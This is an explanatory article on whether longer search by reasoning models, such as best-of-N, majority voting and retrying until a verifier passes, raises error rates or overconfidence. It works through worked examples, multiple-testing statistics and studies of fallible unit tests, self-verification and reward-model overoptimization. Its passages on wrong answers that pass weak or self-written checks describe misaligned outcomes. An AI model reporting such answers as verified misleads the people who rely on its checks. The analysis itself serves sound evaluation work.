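# Does longer search make reasoning models more confident in wrong answers?

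## How reasoning models search, and why statisticians distrust search

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the software usually draws each token at random from a weighted list of candidates, so two runs on the same question can end in different answers. Developers exploit this by letting the working run longer, running the model many times and choosing among the results, or keeping it going until some check passes. All three are search in the sense that the system goes through more possibilities than it reports.

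Search raises accuracy on many hard problems, especially in mathematics and programming. It also resembles trying many analyses and publishing the one that worked, which statisticians warn their students against. How close the resemblance is depends on the kind of search, the check that ends it, and which quantity one worries will increase.

### One question, searched several ways

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes the example question "How many r in raspberry?" The answer is three, but the question is harder for a language model than it looks because the model receives tokens, not letters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which may reach a model as D/EEP/SEE/K. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the word contains, it returned "2" or "3" in ten independent trials. The reasoning model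 DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably found the one D.

The text a model writes while working towards an answer is called a **chain of thought**. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got ordinary models to write one by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. With eight examples, Google's PaLM 540B achieved the best accuracy at the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Today's reasoning models write chains of thought without such examples.

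On the raspberry question, the chain of thought in Muennighoff and colleagues' example went through the letters in order, dropped one of the two adjacent r's near the end, and arrived at 2. The model would have stopped there, but the researchers' software suppressed the marker that ends the thinking and appended the word "Wait". The model then reread the question, counted again and answered 3. This method, called budget forcing, is one way of setting a **reasoning budget**, which is the number of thinking tokens a user allows a model or forces on it. On 30 competition problems from 2024, budget forcing raised their model's score from 50% to 57%. The gain flattened out after about six forced continuations, and forcing too many could send the model into loops. The word "Wait" contains no information about raspberries, and the software would have appended it even if the first count had been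 right, so any improvement must come from the second look.

Most commercial models offer cruder control over how long they think. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, sorted 14 reasoning models by whether they take an effort setting, take a token budget, or need budget forcing. Anthropic is now phasing out token budgets. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, several newer Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.1, reject a fixed budget and accept only an effort level. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that the model skips thinking on simple tasks at the "low" level and has no constraint on thinking depth at the top level. Within each level, the model determines how long it thinks.

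A model can also search by answering the same question several times. Suppose we ask it the raspberry question five times and the chains of thought end in 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3. **Majority voting** returns the most frequent answer, here 3. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They expected that correct lines of reasoning, even different ones, would tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones would reach different answers. With 40 samples per question, PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. But as *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out, a vote returns the wrong answer whenever most samples agree on it. That might well happen with the raspberry question, since the word is split into the same tokens in all five samples.

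**Best-of-N** samples N answers and returns the one that scores highest. Suppose a scoring model gives the two chains ending in 2 scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and the three ending in 3 scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Best-of-5 then returns 2, because one well-written miscount got the highest score. Weighted voting, a hybrid described in *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025), adds up the scores behind each answer and would return 3, by 2.1 to 1.2. In the best-known early use of best-of-N on word problems, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues drew 100 solutions to each problem and let a second, specially trained model pick (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021).

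That second model is a **verifier**, which here means anything that accepts, rejects or scores an answer: a test suite, a proof checker, another model, or the model itself. For the raspberry question, a one-line program that counts letters would never accept a wrong answer, but a language model might accept one if the chain of thought is persuasive. *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) calls infallible verifiers oracles and includes proof checkers among them. It classes unit tests (small programs that try out a piece of code) and language-model judges as imperfect. The number that matters is the **false acceptance rate**, the probability that a verifier accepts an answer given that the answer is wrong, and drawing more samples does not lower it.

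Often no outside verifier is available, so some methods use **self-assessed stopping**, in which the search ends when the model judges its own answer good enough. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) built a simple version in *Think Just Enough*. Each time the model wrote "Wait", their software paused it and asked for one of ten confidence labels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The thinking ended if the model chose "Almost certain". In the raspberry example, if the model first counted 2, the label "Unlikely" would lead to a recount, while "Almost certain" would make 2 the final answer. Across five benchmarks, the method cut QwQ-32B's thinking from an average of 9,260 tokens to 7,512, and accuracy rose slightly, from 76.8% to 79.2%. However, the labels clustered near the top of the scale, so lowering the stopping threshold from "Highly likely" to "Very good chance" changed very little.

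Researchers can also measure confidence by interrupting the model, making it answer immediately, and averaging the probabilities it gave to the tokens of that answer. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter model on competition problems. High readings were associated with correct answers, though the researchers don't treat a reading of 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right. Without a rule to stop it at high confidence, the model generated a median of 1,766 more tokens after its reading first reached 0.95.

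### What could go up

People who say that search "inflates wrong conclusions" may have any of three quantities in mind, and these can move in opposite directions.

Suppose a model is given 100 questions and can decline to answer any of them, for example by saying "I don't know", which is called **abstention**. With short thinking it answers 40 questions and gets 10 of them wrong, while with long thinking it answers 75 and gets 15 wrong.

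| | Short thinking | Long thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 15 |
| Abstentions | 60 | 25 |
| False-claim rate (wrong answers out of all questions) | 10% | 15% |
| False share (wrong answers out of answers given) | 25% | 20% |

With longer thinking, the **false share** fell from 0.25 to 0.20, but the **false-claim rate** rose from 0.10 to 0.15. The false-claim rate is the false share multiplied by the fraction of questions answered (0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10, and 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15). The model's answers were more often correct, but it answered so many more questions that the total number of errors rose. Someone who reads only what the model chose to answer should care about the false share. A firm that sends the model a fixed stream of queries and must deal with every error will look at the false-claim rate.

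Whether the long-thinking model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer only if it is more than a fraction *t* confident, and scoring a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer minus *t*/(1 − *t*). Long thinking gave 30 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones, so it scores higher if the penalty is less than six points, which means *t* below about 86%. At *t* = 90% the penalty is nine points. Short thinking then scores −60 and long thinking −75, both worse than the 0 a model would get by never answering.

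Published figures often hide all this because they usually lead with accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion post to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, reports nearly the same accuracy for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, with 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24% for o4-mini. The first abstained on 52% of questions and the second on 1%. Their false-claim rates were 26% and 75%, which gives false shares of about 54% and 76%. Both measures favour the model that abstained more, but this comparison is between two different models and doesn't show what longer thinking does to either.

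The remaining quantity is **overconfidence**, average stated confidence minus actual accuracy. The table doesn't determine it. Accuracy among the answers given rose from 75% to 80%. If average stated confidence rose from 80% to 95%, overconfidence tripled from 5 points to 15. If confidence stayed at 80%, overconfidence fell from 5 points to zero. Zero average overconfidence is a weak standard, because a model can meet it while being far too confident in some answers and not confident enough in others. Calibration is a stricter standard, which Kalai and colleagues explain with the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage.

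### Twenty tests and one discovery

Statisticians' distrust of search starts from the **p-value**, which is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis is the default assumption, such as "this vitamin does nothing". A researcher who announces an effect only when the p-value is 5% or less will raise a false alarm in at most 5% of the cases where there is no effect.

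That guarantee covers only one test, and running many creates the problem of **multiple testing**. Suppose our researcher tries twenty vitamins, all of them useless. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect. If the tests are independent, the chance that all twenty do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance of at least one false positive. If the researcher then reports only the vitamin that "worked", readers see a p-value below 0.05 but can't judge how strong the evidence is, because they don't know about the other nineteen tests.

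Statisticians have two standard ways to measure this problem. The **family-wise error rate** is the probability of at least one false positive in the batch, here 64%. The **false discovery rate** is the expected share of false positives among all the positives, counted as zero when there are none. It is also 64% for the useless vitamins, because every positive is false when there are no real effects to find. The two rates differ when some effects are real. A large genetic screen that reports 100 genes, 5 of them wrongly, could have a tolerable false discovery rate even though it was almost certain to make at least one error. The false discovery rate is similar to the false share, since both divide by the number of claims made.

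**Optional stopping** means deciding when to stop collecting evidence by looking at the evidence so far. A researcher who keeps recruiting patients until the p-value dips below 5% has many more chances of getting a false positive than the 5% threshold allows for, though statisticians disagree about whether this is a problem for every kind of analysis. A reasoning model that stops searching when it judges its own answer good enough is doing something similar.

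**Selective inference** refers to statistical methods that stay valid when the same data are used to choose which claim to report and to test it. Goeman and Solari (2024) give a simple example in *On selection and conditioning in multiple testing and selective inference*. A researcher who looks only at hypotheses with p-values below some cutoff must then divide each of those p-values by the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.10, a p-value of 0.04, which would usually count as significant, becomes 0.40, which would not.

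The vitamin example doesn't carry over exactly to language models. Best-of-N is the closest match, since each sample is like one of the vitamins and only the winner is reported. Majority voting is a looser fit because the vote uses every sample, and it typically fails when the samples share an error. The twenty-vitamin calculation also assumes that none of the vitamins works. When a question has a findable answer and the verifier never passes a wrong one, more attempts only raise the chance of getting it right.

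### Where the disagreement lies

One position is that search inflates errors, because each further attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass a fallible check, and the answer that passes doesn't show the failed attempts before it. A second is that longer thinking makes confidence more accurate, because the extra working exposes mistakes and helps the model recognize what it doesn't know. A third is that a well-calibrated reasoner needs no correction for search, because if its confidence already accounts for everything it has seen, including dead ends, then answers it holds with 90% confidence will be right 90% of the time, regardless of how the search ended.

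The positions disagree on four questions of fact, and the answers may differ from task to task. The most obvious question is whether the verifier makes mistakes. The letter-counting program doesn't, so the first position's argument doesn't apply to it. Whether the model abstains is less settled. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that its early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, declined questions more often than their non-reasoning counterparts. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse when they raised the reasoning effort on a later model, gpt-oss-20b. Of its new errors on SimpleQA, 95% were on questions it had declined at the lower setting.

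It also matters whether thinking adds evidence. Spelling out "raspberry" clearly does. But when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. If a model doesn't contain the date, further thinking won't add it. The last factor is the **base rate**, the share of questions for which the system could produce a true answer before any checking. In the 100-question example, at least 60 questions were answerable, since long thinking got 60 right. If only 10 had been answerable, a model that answered 75 would have been wrong at least 65 times.

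## The case that search inflates errors: trying again until an answer passes

Suppose a model gets up to twenty attempts at one question. A verifier checks each answer, and the model tries again whenever the check fails. If the model can't solve the question and the verifier accepts one wrong answer in twenty, there is a 64% chance that a wrong answer gets through by the twentieth attempt. The calculation is the same as for the researcher's twenty useless vitamins.

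### The arithmetic of trying again

If the verifier's false acceptance rate is ε, it rejects n independent wrong answers in a row with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and so accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 5%, this is 23% for five attempts and 99.4% for a hundred. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) show in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* that the average number of attempts needed for an acceptance is one divided by the chance that a single attempt passes. At the same 5% rate, a model that can't solve a question will therefore need twenty attempts on average to produce a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

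That covers questions on which every candidate is wrong. Now let the model get a question right with probability α on each attempt, and let the verifier always accept right answers. An attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability α and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − α)ε. Otherwise the search goes on. Among accepted answers, the false share is

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

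With α at 50% and ε at 5%, this is 0.025/0.525, or about 4.8%.

This formula does not contain n. The search reaches a tenth attempt only if the verifier rejected the first nine answers, and the probability of those rejections is the same whether the tenth answer is right or wrong, so it cancels. On a single question with independent attempts, an answer that passes on the tenth try is therefore as likely to be right as one that passes on the first. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the same result in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the verifier's true acceptance rate divided by its false acceptance rate, which here is 1/0.05, or 20. Even odds become 20 to 1 on whichever attempt the answer passes. Allowing more attempts only makes the system more likely to commit to an answer.

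α differs from question to question, and the software can't identify which kind of question it has been given. This weakens what looks like a serious objection to the multiple-testing view, that there is nothing to correct for if late passes are no worse than early ones.

In an example with 100 questions, the model has a 50% chance of being right on each attempt at half of them, and it can't solve the rest. The verifier still accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If no answer passes within the attempt limit, the system abstains.

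| Attempts allowed | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 3.8 | 71.3 | 13% |
| 5 | 46.5 | 13.6 | 39.9 | 23% |
| 20 | 47.6 | 34.5 | 17.9 | 42% |
| 100 | 47.6 | 52.1 | 0.3 | 52% |

Going from one attempt to five adds about 21 right answers and 10 wrong ones. By then the model has answered nearly all the solvable questions, so almost all the remaining ones are unsolvable. Going from five to twenty adds about one right answer and 21 wrong ones. Going from twenty to a hundred adds no right answers and only turns more abstentions into wrong answers.

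An answer that passes on the first attempt is wrong 13% of the time, compared with 62% for one that first passes on the fifth attempt and 98% for one that first passes on the tenth. The verifier is equally good in every row of the table, and for each question the share of passing answers that are wrong stays the same across attempts. The error rate rises because the mix of questions that reach later attempts is different. The number of failed attempts is therefore evidence about the question, which a system leaves out if it reports only the passing answer.

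Suppose a developer tests the system with one attempt per question, finds that 87% of its accepted answers are right, and has it label every accepted answer "87% confident". If the developer later allows twenty attempts without changing the label, only 58% of the accepted answers will be right. The system will then be overconfident by 29 percentage points, although neither the model nor the verifier has changed.

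Accuracy does not show any of this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the exact probability that this kind of search ends in a right answer, and it never falls as the number of attempts grows. Neither does the number of right answers in the table. More search looks harmful only when wrong answers are penalized more than abstentions. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, the best limit in the example is four attempts. If it cancels four, limits of one and two attempts tie for best, and if it cancels eight, the system should not try at all.

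### Programs that passed their tests

Stroebl and colleagues made an early and influential version of this argument in 2024, using evidence from programming. HumanEval and MBPP are two benchmarks of short Python tasks, each with a few unit tests. Other researchers had already added many more hidden tests to both, creating HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as a fallible verifier to accept or reject each program, then ran the accepted programs through the extended tests for a nearly reliable check of whether they were correct. They used at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+, and 50 on MBPP+.

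One task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also converted every number to an integer, so 2.5 would come back as 2. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed.

When the model was weaker, a larger share of its passing programs were wrong. Stroebl and colleagues call this a higher false positive rate, but it is what we have been calling the false share. This limits what search can do for a weak model. If only 80% of its passing programs are right, it can't match a stronger model that is right 90% of the time on the first try, however many attempts it gets. The problem was also concentrated in certain tasks. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong, and the pattern was stronger when the researchers looked only at tasks with poor tests.

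They then scored the results. A right program earned one point, an abstention earned nothing, and a wrong program that passed lost between zero and eight points. The researchers reshuffled each model's 200 programs a thousand times to see how the average score changed with the number of attempts allowed. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. The scoring did not penalize computation, so the low limits come entirely from the wrong programs. The result was weaker for the Code Llama and Command models. Their false share rose much more slowly with extra attempts, so their best limits were far higher when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

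The paper explains the general pattern by the same mechanism as the table above. Most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model, with few in between. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper puts 58% of tasks in an easy group with an 87% success rate and 42% in a hard group with a 13% success rate, and it sets the false acceptance rate at 25%. Those numbers imply that 16% of accepted answers are wrong with one attempt and 28% with unlimited attempts. This increase is much smaller than the one in my invented half-and-half example, from 13% to 52%, because Llama could sometimes solve even the hard tasks.

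### What changes when the model gets better

Iyengar returned to the same released programs in October 2026 and measured the false acceptance rate itself. Across 17 models on HumanEval+, the rate rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The ordering was the same on MBPP+ and on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems.

Iyengar calls this a replication of the 2024 result, but the two results concern different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of weak models' passing programs are wrong, while here a larger share of strong models' wrong programs pass. Both can be true if, for example, a weak model gets 100 of 1,000 programs right and a strong one gets 900 right. At a false acceptance rate of 1.5%, about 14 of the weak model's 900 wrong programs pass, which makes 12% of its passing programs wrong. At a rate of 31%, the tests pass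 31 of the strong model's 100 wrong programs, but only 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) suggests that this happens because a strong model's errors are subtle, so even a verifier that shares none of its biases catches fewer of them. This means ε depends on the model as well as the test suite. If a developer measures ε with last year's model and then switches to a better one, the old figure will probably be too low.

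The refinement concerns verifiers that return a score. Iyengar looked at 19 reward models (models trained to score answers) on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B more often than wrong answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. When Iyengar set a separate passing score for each Llama model, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would give. The reward models had been giving higher scores to both right and wrong answers from the larger model, and a stricter passing score was enough to correct for this, but the same correction can't be made to a test suite that returns only pass or fail.

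### Late passes under human review

According to the table, answers that take longer to pass should be worse. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this prediction directly. They were interested in training, where a common method samples many solutions to a problem and teaches the model to imitate one that passes.

Rao and colleagues start from the same formula for the false share. The number of attempts, N, does not appear in it, but N matters when we use it to estimate the success rate, α. If a question yields its first pass on attempt N, the simplest estimate of its pass rate is 1/N. Some of those passes are the verifier's mistakes, and removing them gives an estimated success rate of (1/N − ε)/(1 − ε), or zero if that is negative. With ε at 5%, a first pass on the second attempt gives an estimated success rate of 47% and a false share of 5%. On the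 eighth attempt, these become 8% and 37%. On the twentieth, the estimated success rate reaches zero, because a verifier with this error rate would pass one in twenty wrong answers anyway. A single pass is weak evidence of the success rate, so they also work through a Bayesian version in which every success rate is equally likely beforehand. They prove that the expected false share still rises with every additional attempt needed.

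The researchers had Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem. A verifier compared each final answer with a reference answer. The researchers then sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a fail, so in the two later groups every earlier attempt had failed. Three people with doctorates in mathematics re-graded 100 passing solutions from each group without knowing which group a solution came from. Two language models graded 1,000 from each group.

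| Share of passing solutions that the grader rejected | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the rise in the human graders' rejection rate from 28% to 35% could easily be chance, but the gap between 28% and 49% is about three standard errors. The model judges graded ten times as many solutions and showed the same upward trend, but they rejected solutions at between a quarter and a half of the human rate. A developer who used either model to audit the search would have seen the trend but badly underestimated the problem.

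All of these solutions had matched the reference answer, so the 49% is not the share of late answers that were wrong. The model judges were told to fail any solution whose reasoning contained a material error or an unjustified jump, even if the final answer was right, and to give no credit for a lucky guess. Rao and colleagues describe the human task only as re-evaluating correctness, but rejection rates this high among solutions with matching answers make sense only if the humans also judged the reasoning.

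The paper includes an example of such a solution, for a problem that asks for the reciprocal of the decimal part of √2. The correct answer is √2 + 1. A Llama model first computed 2.42, then wrote several steps of unrelated words, and finally gave 2.414, which is correct to three decimals.

So the experiment supports a narrower claim than the table does. The longer a solution took to pass, the less likely its reasoning was to be sound. This matters a good deal to someone who wants to learn from the reasoning or train a model on it, but not to someone who needs only the final number and has a reference answer to compare it with.

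*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) comes closer to counting bad outputs that pass, though in a setting far from mathematics. It defines a hard prompt as one where the model rarely produces an acceptable response. On such a prompt, an extra sample is nearly always another bad one. A bad sample either leaves the current winner in place or replaces it with a bad response that scores higher, so it can't turn a false acceptance into a correct decision. The chance of a false acceptance therefore grows with the number of samples. In the experiment, a very small model (270 million parameters) continued movie reviews, and a sentiment classifier stood in for human opinion. The number of unacceptable responses that the reward model approved rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32, while the average quality of the output improved. The system submits the highest-scoring sample,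 which adds a bias of its own, and the size of the effect is not a guide to reasoning models. But the experiment shows, with actual model outputs, that average quality and the number of false acceptances can rise together.

### When more attempts do little harm

The argument doesn't apply to a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a proof checker. With ε at zero, the model abstains on the unsolvable half of the 100 questions however many attempts it makes. This is one reason long searches on open mathematics problems can make sense even when most of them fail. It doesn't matter much if such a checker sometimes rejects a correct answer, since the model can try again.

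The effect also disappears if every question is equally solvable and the checks are independent. Suppose the model has a 50% success rate on all 100 questions. One attempt then gives 50 right answers and 2.5 wrong ones, and unlimited attempts give about 95 right and 5 wrong. The false-claim rate nearly doubles, but the false share stays at 4.8%, and few people would object to the trade. If all the questions are solvable but some are harder, the false share rises a little. With success rates of 50% on half the questions and 20% on the other half, it goes from 8.5% with one attempt to 10.7% with no limit. A false share above one half, as in the last row of the table, requires a large number of questions that the model has almost no chance of solving.

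For cases in between, Iyengar proves that a fallible verifier used over N attempts lowers the probability of ending with a right answer by at most N times its average false acceptance rate, compared with a verifier that accepts the same right answers and no wrong ones. At a rate of one in a thousand, twenty attempts lower that probability by at most two percentage points. The bound covers only lost right answers, so it does not limit false claims on questions the system could never have answered. With a false acceptance rate of ε, the share of those questions that end in a false claim can still reach 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is also about 2% in this example.

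Real test suites can vary widely in how often they accept wrong programs. When Iyengar ran 80,403 CodeContests programs against each problem's public tests, the false acceptance rate was zero on most problems and high on a few. A long search does little damage on most problems but a lot on those few. A developer who looked only at the average rate would overestimate the risk on most problems and underestimate it on the few.

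### When the model checks its own answers

The argument so far assumes, as *Odds Law* explicitly does, that the chance of the verifier accepting a wrong answer doesn't depend on how the model produced it. A test suite written by someone else can come close to meeting that condition, but a model judging its own work usually can't.

When the model checks its count on the raspberry question, for instance, it receives the same tokens again, so the weakness that produced the wrong answer also makes that answer look right. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, calls this common-mode failure, an engineering term. If an agent misreads the specification and then writes both the program and the tests from that misreading, the program will pass the tests even though both are wrong.

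This happens in practice. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined agents that wrote engineering simulations and checked their own results. In 71 of the completed submissions that failed (28.5%), the program and the agent's reference calculation shared an error or an untested assumption. In one task, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected test results.

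*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were higher when it had produced that answer itself. Six models judged the same collection of wrong answers to questions about medical images, which came from all six of them. They judged in a fresh context, without being told which model had written each answer. The difference remained after adjusting for judges that accept too much from every model and for errors that fool every judge, so general leniency alone doesn't explain it.

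Models' self-checks are also much more reliable when they find an error than when they find none. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten models on command-line tasks. The models tried to check their work 99.5% of the time. About 93% of the errors their checks reported were real, but many wrong solutions passed. A model that searches until its answer passes its own check therefore stops on the less reliable result. It discards the mistakes it can recognize and keeps going until it reaches either a right answer or a mistake it can't recognize.

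The multiple-testing view tends to overlook that shared blind spots make ε larger but don't always make errors grow with the number of attempts. Suppose that on 5% of the unsolvable questions the model always gives the same wrong answer and approves it, while on the rest it rejects every answer it produces. The average false acceptance rate is 5%, as before, but all the false acceptances happen on the first attempt, so allowing a hundred attempts adds none. The steep growth in the table requires wrong answers that vary between attempts, so that each has a new chance of passing the check. Models presumably fall somewhere between repeating a fixed error and making varied guesses.

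*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking the same answer several times from drawing new answers. Repeated checking protects very well against wrong answers if the checks are independent. Three independent checks that each accept 5% of wrong answers will accept only 0.7% by majority vote. But the paper adds that repeated agreement from a learned judge doesn't show that its checks are independent.

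In Iyengar's data, the effect of voting depended on how much the judges' mistakes overlapped. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers passed at least six of the eight language-model judges. A single call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of wrong answers, ten times the rate in the table. Taking the majority of nine such calls raised this to 53.4%, because voting amplifies the verdict that most judges already give. The judges' mistakes overlapped less on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and with 64 candidates per question they raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

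## The case that search inflates errors: picking the highest score

Best-of-N always returns the highest-scoring candidate, however low its score, so it never abstains. A wrong answer has to outscore every other candidate to be returned, whereas in accept-or-reject search it only has to pass a fixed threshold. The winning score rises as N grows, even if the answers don't improve.

### The winner's curse

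Suppose the verifier's score for each answer is the answer's true quality plus a random error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Their variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest of ten scores averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2.

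Quality and error vary equally, so among answers that score 2.2 they contribute half each on average, and the expected quality is 1.1. The other nine scores don't change this, because they carry no information about the winner's error. More generally, the part of a score's lead over the average that is real is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies this formula to reward models. The **winner's curse** is the tendency of the top-scoring candidate to be worse than its score suggests.

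| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

In this example, a larger search does find better candidates, with the winner of 100 better on average than the winner of 10. But on average half of the winning score is error, so taking the score at face value overestimates the winner's quality by 1.1 with 10 candidates and by 1.8 with 100. The gains in quality also shrink as the search grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that the expected maximum of N standard normal draws is never more than √(2 ln N). Going from 10 candidates to 100 adds 0.7 to the winner's quality, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.5.

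Many real judges are less accurate than an equal split between quality and error implies. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a language-model judge on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but much of that came from differences between prompts, which don't help choose among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27. In the normal model, best-of-N achieves a share of the possible improvement equal to this correlation. That share is 71% in the table and would be 27% for this judge, but the measured share was 21%. The judge's coarse scores tied in 67% of comparisons, which probably explains some of the shortfall. When the judge compared two answers directly instead of scoring them separately, its share in a best-of-2 test rose from 21%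 to 61%.

### From decision analysis to reward models

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who estimate the value of several options and choose the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In one of their examples, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, which is entirely error. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures in 2007 but kept the finding that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. This makes sense because a clearly better option can win without luck.

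In these examples the winner is overrated, but choosing it does no harm. Gao and colleagues found that selection could also make answers worse. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then picked the answers that a small model scored highest and scored those again with the gold model. As they chose from more answers, the winners' gold scores first rose and then fell.

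Gao and colleagues measured the amount of selection by a distance d, which for best-of-N is √(ln N − (N − 1)/N). The gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly that rate falls as d grows. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Because d grows slowly, from 1.2 at ten candidates to 1.9 at a hundred and 3.2 at 60,000, the score may not start to fall until N is large. They chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

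Gao and colleagues found that the amount of training data for the small reward models also mattered, but they found no clean law for it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since proposed one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the square of Gao and colleagues' distance, the gain in true quality grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. For best-of-N, K is about ln N − 1, so benefiting from ten times as many candidates takes roughly ten times as much preference data. The law limits the gain but doesn't determine whether quality falls after the search reaches that limit.

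### When more candidates make the winner worse

As Gao and colleagues pointed out, independent normal errors can't make expected quality decline as the score rises. If half of every score advantage reflects a real difference in quality, a higher score always means higher expected quality.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out how the quality of the top-scoring answer changes as more answers are scored, for several kinds of scoring error, when quality has an upper limit. An extremely high score can come from high quality or from a large error, and the likelier explanation depends on how quickly large errors become rare. With normal errors, they become rare so quickly that high quality remains the likelier explanation, and the top-scoring answer keeps improving. With Laplace errors, which have a thicker tail, its quality levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed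 errors, such as those from a Student's t distribution, a very high score is almost no evidence of quality, and the top-scoring answer eventually becomes no better than a randomly chosen one. It can become even worse if errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones, because the highest scores then come mostly from bad answers.

The same thing can happen when a reward model overrates only one rare kind of mistake. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, 49% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% contain a mistake that the reward model scores above everything else. The reward model makes no other errors, so it ranks the right answer higher in 98% of right–wrong pairs. Best-of-N returns a right answer if the N candidates include at least one right answer and none of the 1%, which has probability 0.99ᴺ − 0.49ᴺ. Accuracy rises from 50% with one candidate to 90% with four and 93% with six,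 then falls to 53% with 64 and 37% with 100. A developer who tested only up to six candidates would not see the decline.

Systematic errors don't have to be this extreme. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. With few candidates, the group with the higher average score tends to win. With many, the group whose scores are more spread out wins. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy rises and then falls. For normally distributed scores, the wrong answers catch up at around

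N = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

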